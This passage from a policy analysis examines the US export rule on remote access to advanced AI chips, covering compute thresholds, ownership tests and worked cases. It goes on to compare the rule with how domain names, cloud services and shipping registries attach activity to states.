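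4. The supplier knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it.

BIS will judge applications case by case. It can also tell a supplier directly that a particular shipment needs a licence.

**Linked data centres.** A provider can't stay below the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites count together if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, even if they are linked only digitally. A customer could still try renting 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers, none of which knows about the other rentals. Splitting the chips this way would make training a large model slow and difficult, but it would matter much less for running a finished one, since separate machines can answer separate requests.

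The rule covers indirect access, so it still applies when a customer rents through a reseller. It also covers customers who use the computing power to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If an Indonesian firm trains a model for a Chinese bank on rented chips, the rule covers that computing power even though nobody at the bank uses the machines. It is less clear whether a data centre that runs somebody else's model and sells the answers to a Chinese company is supplying a model in this sense.

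**Later changes of use.** If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later begins serving Chinese ones, its owner or operator needs its own licence (National Law Review, 2026). The supplier must warn the owner or operator of this when selling the chips. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline could face restrictions on future chip exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

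Access does not count if the customer uses it exclusively for a commercial recommender system, which picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. Anyone relying on this exclusion must file a notice with BIS. Exclusive use will be hard to check, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day.

To show that it did not know about a restricted customer, a supplier is expected to obtain details of how the data centre screens its own customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. This makes it risky for a supplier not to ask, and puts much of the work on the data centre, which could lose a customer if its checks are thorough.

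### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Each multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre can give restricted companies 757 H100s without passing it.

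National Law Review made the same calculation for several other chips:

| Chip | TPP of each | Number needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia also sells the B300 in racks of 72, so four racks are enough. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer in most countries receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. That was an annual limit on computing power received, whereas the new threshold applies to computing power in use and never resets.

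The threshold allows too little computing power to train a frontier model. If 757 H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which the proposed FRONTIER Act would begin to cover a developer, and just over a year to reach the 10^25 at which the EU presumes a model presents systemic risk. Training with 8-bit numbers might halve those times. A restricted company could still use the chips to fine-tune someone else's model or to run one for many users.

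### Headquarters or ownership?

Law firms have described the customers covered by the rule in different ways. Jones Day includes any entity that is located or based in a restricted country, or owned or controlled by people there. This is broader than the condition for needing a licence, which depends only on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

The wider wording comes from the note on customer checks, which requires a data centre's checks to show whether its customers are "subject to direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in a restricted country. According to National Law Review, BIS said this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. A supplier must therefore ask about ownership, but ownership alone does not make a licence necessary.

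The difference between the two tests matters in cases like these:

- A Chinese company owns 30% of a Singaporean start-up and does not control it. The checks should find the stake, but the start-up does not appear to need a licence, because its ultimate parent is not in China.
- A Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore owns a company there. Neither test depends on citizenship, so the company is not covered.
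- An American carmaker has a subsidiary in Shanghai. The subsidiary is a company with its headquarters in China, so it seems to be covered despite its American parent. A branch office in Shanghai would probably not be, because it is part of the American company.
- A start-up moves its headquarters and parent company from Beijing to Singapore, as the founders of Manus tried to do. It no longer meets the condition for a licence if the move is genuine. A supplier that found Chinese investors during the checks would need to make sure that the people in Singapore really ran the company.

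BIS has used a numerical ownership test in another rule. In September 2025 it announced that it was extending its lists of restricted companies to any business at least 50% owned by listed companies, though it suspended that rule two months later. Section 744.24 gives no percentage, which supports the narrower reading but leaves some cases unclear, such as a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Malaysian company, which may have no single ultimate parent.

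The EU's proposed cloud law also concerns foreign control, but of the company that provides the service, while the American rule concerns foreign control of the company that buys it.

### A Singapore subsidiary renting in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese technology company has a subsidiary in Singapore, which rents 500 H100s in a Malaysian data centre. The rule covers the subsidiary only because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The chips total 7,916,000 TPP, which is below the threshold, so section 744.24 would not require a licence, though small changes to these facts can alter the result.

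| Change to the facts | Licence under section 744.24? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It rents 500 B200s instead | Yes | 18,000,000 TPP |
| It also rents 300 H100s at a linked site in Thailand | Yes | The total is 12,665,600 TPP |
| Another Chinese-owned customer rents 300 H100s in the same building | Probably | BIS seems to add restricted customers together |
| It rents 800 H100s through a Singaporean reseller | Yes | Indirect access counts |
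| It uses 800 H100s only to recommend videos | No, after a filing with BIS | Recommender exclusion |
| It rents 800 H100s in Texas | No | Nobody has exported the chips |

This is uncertain because the law firms' accounts differ. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes access for "companies", while Katten refers to a single company. A cautious supplier would count all its restricted customers together, since a customer could otherwise easily avoid the rule by dividing a large order among several subsidiaries.

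Other controls may apply below the threshold. BIS now interprets the 2023 control as covering a data centre that mainly serves a restricted company, using a 50% test. If the Malaysian data centre had only 900 H100s, the subsidiary's 500 would be 56% of them, so new chips for the site would appear to need a licence. If the subsidiary bought the chips itself, the 2023 control would apply without any threshold.

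Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. An exemption covers recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the parties report each month what they shipped, to whom and where. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, but it would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it rented enough of them to the subsidiary.

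One case shows how hard it may be to find the parent. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. It first signed the lease through a Singapore subsidiary, then set up a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent. If each server held eight H100s, as is common, the total was about 38 million TPP, more than three times the new threshold. The rule would cover that arrangement, but finding it would require checking beyond the local directors and the offshore company.

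### The Remote Access Security Act

The law is clearest when a supplier ships a new chip, because BIS has long been able to control exports based on how the buyer will use them. It is less clear when an operator in Malaysia rents out chips it already has. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", an existing category in the export regulations. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that those regulations did not cover providing computing power, since the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

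The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. It would not set a threshold or name any customers, so BIS would still need a rule such as section 744.24. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended.

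The current bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. The bill will lapse too unless the Senate approves it, separately or as part of the annual defence bill, before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Section 744.24 does not depend on the bill and would remain in force.

BIS's support for the bill could help a company challenge the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had apparently assumed it needed a change in the law, and the company could argue that BIS then claimed the same power without one. BIS could reply that section 744.24 regulates chips and their use, and that the bill would only have clarified an existing power. That reply is convincing for new shipments but weaker for old ones. A court may not decide the matter soon, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from ordinary judicial review.

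BIS also maintains that the 2023 control always covered rentals, though many companies had thought otherwise. A data centre operator that rented chips to a Chinese customer in 2024 could therefore, in theory, have broken the rules without knowing it. The 90-day transition suggests that BIS is more interested in bringing existing contracts into the licensing system than in punishing past rentals, but it is not an amnesty. The rule seems to have been contentious within the government as well. In its announcement, BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

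### Who controls a country's computing power

The United States can also exercise authority over rented chips through the companies that run data centres. In Richardson and colleagues' dataset of 775 foreign data centre projects, the average American-run project had about four times the investment of the others. American companies so accounted for almost half of the total value, and their share would be 84% if all the unidentified operators were American. Investment is an imperfect measure of computing power because land and electricity cost more in some countries, and companies do not always build what they announce.

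Richardson and colleagues conclude that operators could complement export controls, because the United States can give orders to an American operator about chips that have already left the country.

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), add the chip maker to this picture. They surveyed the AI chips that large public cloud providers offered in different countries, and distinguished three levels of sovereignty over computing power:

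- **Territory:** the data centre is in the country, so its government can inspect it or cut the power.
- **Provider:** a domestic company owns and runs the data centre, so a foreign government cannot give orders to its parent.
- **Chips:** a domestic company supplies the chips, so a foreign government cannot stop the supply.

The survey found AI chips in the public cloud in just over thirty countries, so most states lack even the first level. Most of the countries that have these chips depend on American suppliers. The survey does not cover private data centres or government supercomputers, so a country could have more computing power than these results show.

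Section 744.24 works at the level of chips. A Malaysian company that owns a data centre in Johor has achieved the first two levels for Malaysia, but it still needs American permission to rent more than a certain number of chips to a Chinese customer. It may still need that permission if it buys from a manufacturer outside the United States, because American rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and they still apply after a chip is built into a foreign server.

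### The case for controlling rentals

The main argument for the rule is that a developer gains almost as much from renting a chip as from buying one. If the United States has good reason to keep 2,000 advanced chips from a laboratory in Beijing, that reason still applies when the laboratory rents the chips from a data centre in Johor. A ban on sales that allowed unlimited rentals would mostly change where data centres were built.

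The rule is also narrower than the Diffusion Rule. It sets no national limit on chips, and a Malaysian hospital or a German carmaker can rent as many as it wants. This makes the rule easier to defend to allies, though suppliers have to pay for the checks even when none of their customers is Chinese.

The threat of punishment is also credible. American officials cannot enter a data centre in Malaysia, but they can punish the supplier and stop future shipments. They have also collected penalties from foreign companies. According to BIS, the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay the agency $36 million for supplying Huawei with products made outside the United States. But Bosch reported itself and has a large American business. A small data centre operator with no other ties to the United States would have less reason to cooperate once it had all the chips it wanted.

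Critics reply that Chinese companies will switch to chips made in China. An American or Malaysian provider can cut off a company that rents from it, which Egan and Heim saw as an advantage of controlling access instead of sales. If the company buys Huawei's chips instead, the United States loses that influence and any information the provider could have given it. This is a good argument against a complete ban but a weaker one against a licensing system, which could allow rentals that the government considered harmless, but only if BIS actually grants licences.

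BIS's other policies make its approach harder to predict. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a chip with the same TPP as the H100, to approved customers in China. The Federal Register text (2026) keeps a presumption of denial for chips re-exported to China from other countries. It would be odd if a company could own H200s in Shanghai more easily than it could rent them in Kuala Lumpur, since a provider could switch off the rented chips.

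Because of the exception for data centres in the United States, a Chinese company can rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without a licence under section 744.24. American authorities can search the building and give orders to the operator, but they may not know who the customer is, because the Commerce Department did not finish its 2024 draft rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. Finishing that rule would close a larger gap than lowering the threshold abroad.

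The rule is a poor substitute for the oversight Egan and Heim proposed. They wanted governments to know about anyone training a frontier model, whereas section 744.24 depends on where the customer has its headquarters, regardless of how it uses the chips, except for recommender systems. The threshold therefore covers a Chinese insurer analysing claims on 800 H100s but not a reckless London developer with 50,000.

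### Objections from host states

Governments that host data centres have reason to object that the United States is choosing their companies' customers. Malaysian law, for example, allows a non-American company that runs a data centre in Johor to serve a Chinese customer. The transaction's only connection with the United States may be the origin of the chips.

European governments rejected a similar claim in 1982, when the United States tried to stop companies in Europe from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and the United States withdrew the measures within months. The point remains unsettled in international law, but countries that depend on American chips are less able to resist than Europe was over the pipeline.

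Another complaint is that the rules treat local cloud companies worse than American ones. In the five countries where every shipment needs a licence, a local company has to apply and wait, while an American competitor only has to send monthly reports. The United States can justify some difference because it can more easily punish an American company that breaks the rules. But even a local company with a good record and the same reporting duties would be at a disadvantage, which gives customers in Malaysia or Brazil a reason to use an American provider.

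Treatment also varies with a country's relationship to Washington. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless they involve only approved organisations. In July 2026, BIS approved the Emirati government and several companies, and cited the country's commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure. Even an ally can be treated less favourably, as Israel is under another part of the November rule. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers cannot obtain one of the two statuses that let foreign factories make and ship their advanced chips without a licence.

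BIS plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing, according to Legal 500. These measures could punish companies there that have followed the rules. The threat of them also puts pressure on governments to do some of the checking themselves. Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips in July 2025. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose how many chips they import and how much power they use, The Vanguard USA reported.

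Those figures would help find missing chips, but they would not show who rents the rest. For that, Malaysia would need its own register of large compute customers and their parent companies. The register would let Malaysia decide which customers to accept. It might also make American licences easier to get, because BIS considers a country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when reviewing applications. Malaysia would have to decide how much of the register to share with the United States, and Chinese customers might leave if it shared everything.

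## How far the domain and cloud models carry over to AI

A Malaysian register of compute customers would work rather like a domain registry. The reasoning behind such borrowings is that attachment works for domains and cloud services, that AI resembles them, and that attachment should therefore work for AI too. For this to follow, five premises have to be true of AI:

1. Some organisation controls a point that users cannot easily route around.
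2. Somebody can verify the link to a state at a tolerable cost.
3. The provider or user cannot easily shed the link.
4. The state that the link points to is willing and able to supervise.
5. States have a way to settle conflicting claims.

### The premises compared

Domains and clouds do not fully meet these conditions either, so the useful comparison is with how they work in practice.

| Premise | Country-code domains | Cloud services | AI developers | Compute customers |
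|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control point | Yes, for names in use | Mostly | Only while weights stay private | Yes for large training runs, less for running models |
| Verification | Partly | Yes for location, partly for control | Yes for the seat, partly for a model's origin | No, if the customer hides its parent |
| Hard to shed | Yes for registries, no for many holders | Yes for data centres | No for the seat, yes for the market | No, unless the rule follows the parent |
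| Willing and able state | Usually | Usually | Uncertain | Hardly applies |
| Conflicts settled | Mostly avoided | Sometimes, for data | No | No |

The registry for .ca can stop any .ca name from resolving, and nobody else can restore it. The holder can start again under another domain but loses the address its customers know. A customer that leaves a cloud provider has to rebuild its systems elsewhere. An AI developer can likewise cut users off from its model, but only if it has kept the weights private, and those users can often turn to a rival.

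Large training runs are the hardest kind of AI computing to move out of a government's reach, because they need thousands of linked chips from a few suppliers. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that China's Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese provider. Those chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of 540 million, 45 times the threshold in the new American rule, and an order that large is difficult to hide. But a model can also gain ability by computing for longer when it answers, which a government that watched only training would miss. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might then need only 10^24.

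Verification is easiest when the facts are public or physical. A developer's registered seat appears in a company register, and an auditor can visit a data centre. Domain registries have more trouble verifying their registrants, as the failed .us checks showed. Compute customers are harder still to check, because the American rule depends on the customer's ultimate parent, which an offshore company can conceal.

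A data centre cannot move, and a country-code registry that left its country would no longer meet IANA's residence requirement. Holders of domain names have more freedom, and many British holders kept their .eu names by changing the registered address. A developer can move its head office within months, as Manus did, but it can escape rules based on sales only by giving up the customers. A compute customer can set up a new company within days, but if the rule is based on the parent company, it must also hide who owns the new one.

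The fourth premise usually holds for domains and clouds, despite failures such as Ireland's delay over the e-Evidence rules. It is less certain for AI developers. The United States has the means to supervise them, but Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Many smaller states lack the experts to supervise them.

For compute customers, the link serves a different purpose. A connection with Canada makes somebody eligible for a .ca name, but a company can be barred from renting chips because its headquarters are in China. The United States uses the location of a customer's headquarters to decide whom its suppliers may serve. It does not expect China to supervise these customers, so the rule's effect depends on whether the United States can enforce it.

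Country-code domains mostly avoid conflicts between states because each has one registry in one place, but cloud services are exposed to them. In 2016 the Internet & Jurisdiction Project, a policy network of governments, companies and civil society groups, warned of a "legal arms race" over the internet (Fortune, 2016). OVHcloud still faces conflicting demands from an Ontario judge and French law. American agreements with the UK and Australia deal with some conflicts over data, but states have no comparable arrangement for orders to stop training a model or cut off a customer.

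### Ships and the "genuine link"

Shipping is the standard example of attachment to a state by registration alone. A ship takes the nationality of the state where its owner registers it, and that state has almost exclusive authority over it on the high seas. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets every state set its own conditions for registration. It also says that "there must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship", but does not define the link.

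In October 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but its owner was in Cyprus and its managers in Scotland. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality because Saint Vincent had no authority over the owner or operator and so could not control the ship. Saint Vincent pointed to a local company that represented the owner, and to yearly safety surveys by private inspection societies.

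The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected Guinea's objection. Its reasoning in ITLOS's *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999) was as follows:

1. Article 91 requires a genuine link but does not provide that other states may ignore a ship's nationality if the link is missing.
2. A 1956 draft would have made the link a condition for recognition by other states. The treaty that followed in 1958 left this out, and the present convention does the same.
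3. Article 94 offers a different remedy. A state that doubts whether the flag state controls a ship can report the facts, and the flag state must then investigate.
4. The link therefore exists to make flag states carry out their duties better. It does not give other states grounds to challenge a registration.

The tribunal also found that Guinea had not proved the absence of a link. The judgment left the requirement with little force, because the main remedy when a flag state neglects its duties is to complain to that state.

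Many shipowners use "flags of convenience", the registries of states that accept foreign-owned ships and often offer lower taxes and lighter rules. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) reports in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* that more than 70% of the world's merchant fleet is in such registries. Owners can also change flags. Treves, a judge on the tribunal, noted that all but two of its early cases involved ships that had changed flag at least once and had only modest connections with their flag state.

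Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a flag state's willingness matters more than its size. Liberia and the Marshall Islands run respected registries with a few offices abroad, private inspectors and the power to deregister bad ships. The greater danger comes from states that knowingly shelter the "shadow fleet", about 600 mostly old tankers that often carry sanctioned oil. Gabon let a company in the United Arab Emirates run its registry, which became the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage in 2024. The Cook Islands registered about 50 ageing tankers that year, although it expected its registry to earn only NZ$66,000 a year.

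Cavalcanti de Mello Filho would let other states refuse to recognise the authority of a flag state that is plainly unwilling to control its ships. On this reading, *Saiga* protects only the validity of a registration. That is hard to reconcile with the judgment, because the tribunal also denied that Guinea could "refuse to recognize" the ship's right to its flag. But the tribunal was dealing with a missing link between ship and flag state, so a case of proven and deliberate neglect might end differently.

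An AI developer's seat could become like a flag of convenience if a state offered registration and little else. Moving a laboratory's staff is much harder than changing a ship's flag, but the developer could move only its parent company on paper, which is not much harder.

### Port inspection and its equivalents

Shipping's main remedy is port inspection, which doesn't change how ships are registered. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and caused the largest oil spill of its kind until then. In 1982, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors check whether a ship meets international treaties on safety, pollution and working conditions. They can detain it until the owner fixes serious faults, and ban repeat offenders.

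In 2025 the members of this agreement, which now include Canada, carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). A similar group in the Asia-Pacific made a record 35,546 inspections, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

The European figures support the view that open registries are not necessarily bad. From 2023 to 2025, 3.2% of inspections of Marshall Islands ships and 4.4% of inspections of Liberian ships led to detention, compared with 32% for Cameroon. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so these rates do not describe whole fleets. The Paris MoU also acknowledges a gap in the system, which is that substandard ships can pass along a coast without calling at any port.

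For AI, the closest equivalent to inspecting ships in port is control at the point of sale. The European Commission can test a general-purpose model and order its withdrawal from the EU market, wherever the developer is based. But a developer can change a model the day after a test, while a ship usually changes slowly between inspections. People can also obtain published weights without dealing with a seller, so this control can miss them, just as port inspections miss tankers that never enter a port.

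Port inspectors also have agreed standards to apply. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists shipping and aviation among its models for AI, and recommends common standards with continuous oversight. Shipping had safety treaties well before 1982, which suggests that standards alone are not enough. But AI inspectors would need them too, because an inspector without an agreed standard would be applying one country's preferences.

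Chip supply is another possible checkpoint. When the United States agreed in January to consider sales of chips such as the H200 to China, it required an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it left the country. According to the Federal Register text, applicants must also list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

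Software cannot evade this physical inspection. But the laboratory confirms only what the chips can do, and the list shows only who will use them. Neither reveals whether a developer is careful. Unlike ships, which return to port, the chips leave for good, so the supplier gets another chance to refuse only when the customer needs newer ones.

A government would therefore need both checkpoints, one for what a model does and one for who receives computing power. A developer that trained a model on Chinese chips and then published the weights would avoid both.

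### A customer behind seven companies

A Chinese laboratory that wanted about 5,000 H100s could set up seven companies in different countries, each with local directors, and have each rent 700 chips from a different provider. Each rental would come to about 11.1 million TPP, just below the American threshold of 12 million, but together they would total about 77.6 million.

Because the laboratory splits its order, no data centre passes the threshold, so section 744.24 might not require a licence even if every supplier knew who was behind the order. Using shell companies to hide the owner matters if another control applies, or if one data centre has other Chinese customers that bring its total over the threshold. Tan adds that the users can disguise their location with virtual private networks.

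If the laboratory could link all 4,900 chips without losing speed, it would reach 10^25 operations in about two months and 10^26 in about 20 months, assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. But the distance between the sites would slow training considerably, and the linked sites might count as one data centre under the rule.

The .us registry could trace bulk registrations from the names that failed its random check because it had every .us name in one database. No such database exists for everyone who rents chips. Large merchant ships can be tracked because each keeps one identification number for life, even if its name, owner or flag changes. That number belongs to the hull, and a compute customer has no equivalent physical object to number.

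Monitoring what customers do on the machines is not an easy substitute. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Architecture* notes that encryption would make malicious use hard to monitor, and that disconnecting a whole country would also cut off its innocent users. Ansari points out that customer checks suit long training jobs better than the huge numbers of small, automated requests sent to finished models.

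Governments could instead make providers report large rentals of computing power to a shared register, along with the customer's owners and payment details. Investigators could then look for the same bank account or staff behind several companies. This would probably catch careless evasion. But governments would have to pool information about their own companies' customers, and evaders would likely rent in any country that refused.

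### A provider under contradictory orders

An American company runs a data centre in Malaysia. The US government orders it to cut off a customer that officials believe belongs to a Chinese laboratory. The customer denies this and persuades a Malaysian judge to order the company to keep serving it until trial, which the company cannot do without disobeying the US order.

Malaysia's claim rests on territory and the American claim on the operator's nationality. Richardson and colleagues observe that a government's claim gives it control only if the government has enough power to enforce the claim, the company cooperates or an agreement supports it. The United States would probably prevail at first, because engineers in Seattle could cut off the customer remotely and the parent company has more to lose at home. Malaysia could then fine the local subsidiary or punish its managers.

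Cloud law does not resolve this conflict, because the CLOUD Act's special procedure covers disclosing data, not ending a service. The law of the sea is more helpful because it divides authority largely by place. The flag state governs a ship on the high seas, and the port state can detain it in port. A similar division for AI would let Malaysian courts decide what happens to machines in Malaysia and let the United States decide whether to send more chips. American officials could reasonably object that a laboratory might finish a training run while the judge considered the case.

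The two governments could avoid much of this by agreeing on a procedure before the chips arrive. The American licence could require the provider to suspend a suspected customer, and Malaysia could accept that condition in return for a prompt hearing in its own courts. The provider would preserve the customer's files in the meantime. Customers would know the terms when they signed their contracts, so a judge would have less reason to order the service to continue. It would still be unclear who should compensate a customer who turned out to be innocent.

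### Arguments over the internet as a model

Several writers have proposed ICANN as a model for AI. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents it as a successful example of polycentric governance, in which several centres share authority. According to the paper, ICANN follows principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that manage shared resources well. Its groups have defined roles, the people affected help make the rules, meetings are open, and sanctions can go as far as removing the board.

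In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, published on CircleID, Sophia Bekele disputes ICANN's record on accountability. Bekele lists applicants who won independent reviews against ICANN but gained little, including one that was awarded $235,000 in fees but did not get the domains it wanted. Bekele, whose organisation failed to obtain .africa, has a personal stake, and a few disputes cannot show how ICANN treats most people. Bekele argues more persuasively that ICANN coordinates names and leaves content alone, whereas an AI regulator would have to judge what developers and users do.

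Charles Mok, who has served on ICANN committees, identifies a deeper difference between domains and AI in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. A domain name must lead to the same place for everyone, which gives people a reason to accept one coordinator and pay for it. But hardly anyone wants a single AI for the whole world, and most governments prefer a choice of suppliers. Even so, Mok thinks AI governance should copy the internet's practice of sharing power with civil society.

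Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Had a North Star* makes a broader case for the internet's division of labour, in which engineers wrote standards, companies built services and governments set public policy. But internet standards largely enforce themselves, because a company that ignores them ends up with a product that cannot connect. An AI developer that ignores a safety standard may still have a model that works and sells, so somebody other than the engineers who write the standard has to enforce it.

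Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, accepts much of this in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*. Kleinwächter would keep the internet's openness and broad participation, but argues that AI needs binding rules far more than the internet does because its risks are greater and its systems act more autonomously. The obstacle to such rules is political, as the head of the White House science office told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

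Mueller objects to treating AI as a separate thing to govern, and *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes it as part of a global system of computers, networks, data and software. In the Tech Policy Press interview *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, Mueller called attempts to tie this system to territory "not viable", partly because anyone can copy an open model. When the interviewer, Justin Hendrix, replied that many states were seeking more control anyway, Mueller agreed but expected them to discover that it does not work.

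Mueller is right about published weights but underestimates the importance of hardware. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, so territory gives at least one government a great deal of power over large training runs. That makes it harder to dismiss Mueller's warning in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2025) that proposals to govern AI often either cannot work or would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree. A state that controls chips for safety reasons can also use that control to gain an advantage in trade.

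Supporters of cloud governance want providers to keep records, check customers and enforce rules. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but Ansari rated none adequate against a capable state running a model itself. Ansari also warns that rules aimed only at large cloud companies would miss open-weight models running elsewhere. These are good reasons not to rely on providers alone, but the checks may still stop companies or criminals even if they cannot stop a government.

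Tan reports an argument for keeping Chinese customers on American clouds. US surveillance law lets agencies collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad, so the customers' work could reveal what Chinese laboratories can do. But Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries for this reason, which would limit what the agencies learn.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to oil instead. In the twentieth century, American and British companies obtained exclusive rights over oil-producing land in the Middle East, and the paper describes a similar dependence when governments buy "sovereign" AI from foreign companies. It acknowledges that oil companies came for a resource the country already had, while AI companies bring one to sell. This difference weakens the buyer's position in one respect,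 because a government that nationalised an oil field could keep pumping, but one that nationalised a data centre would still need a foreign supplier to replace its chips, which soon fall behind.
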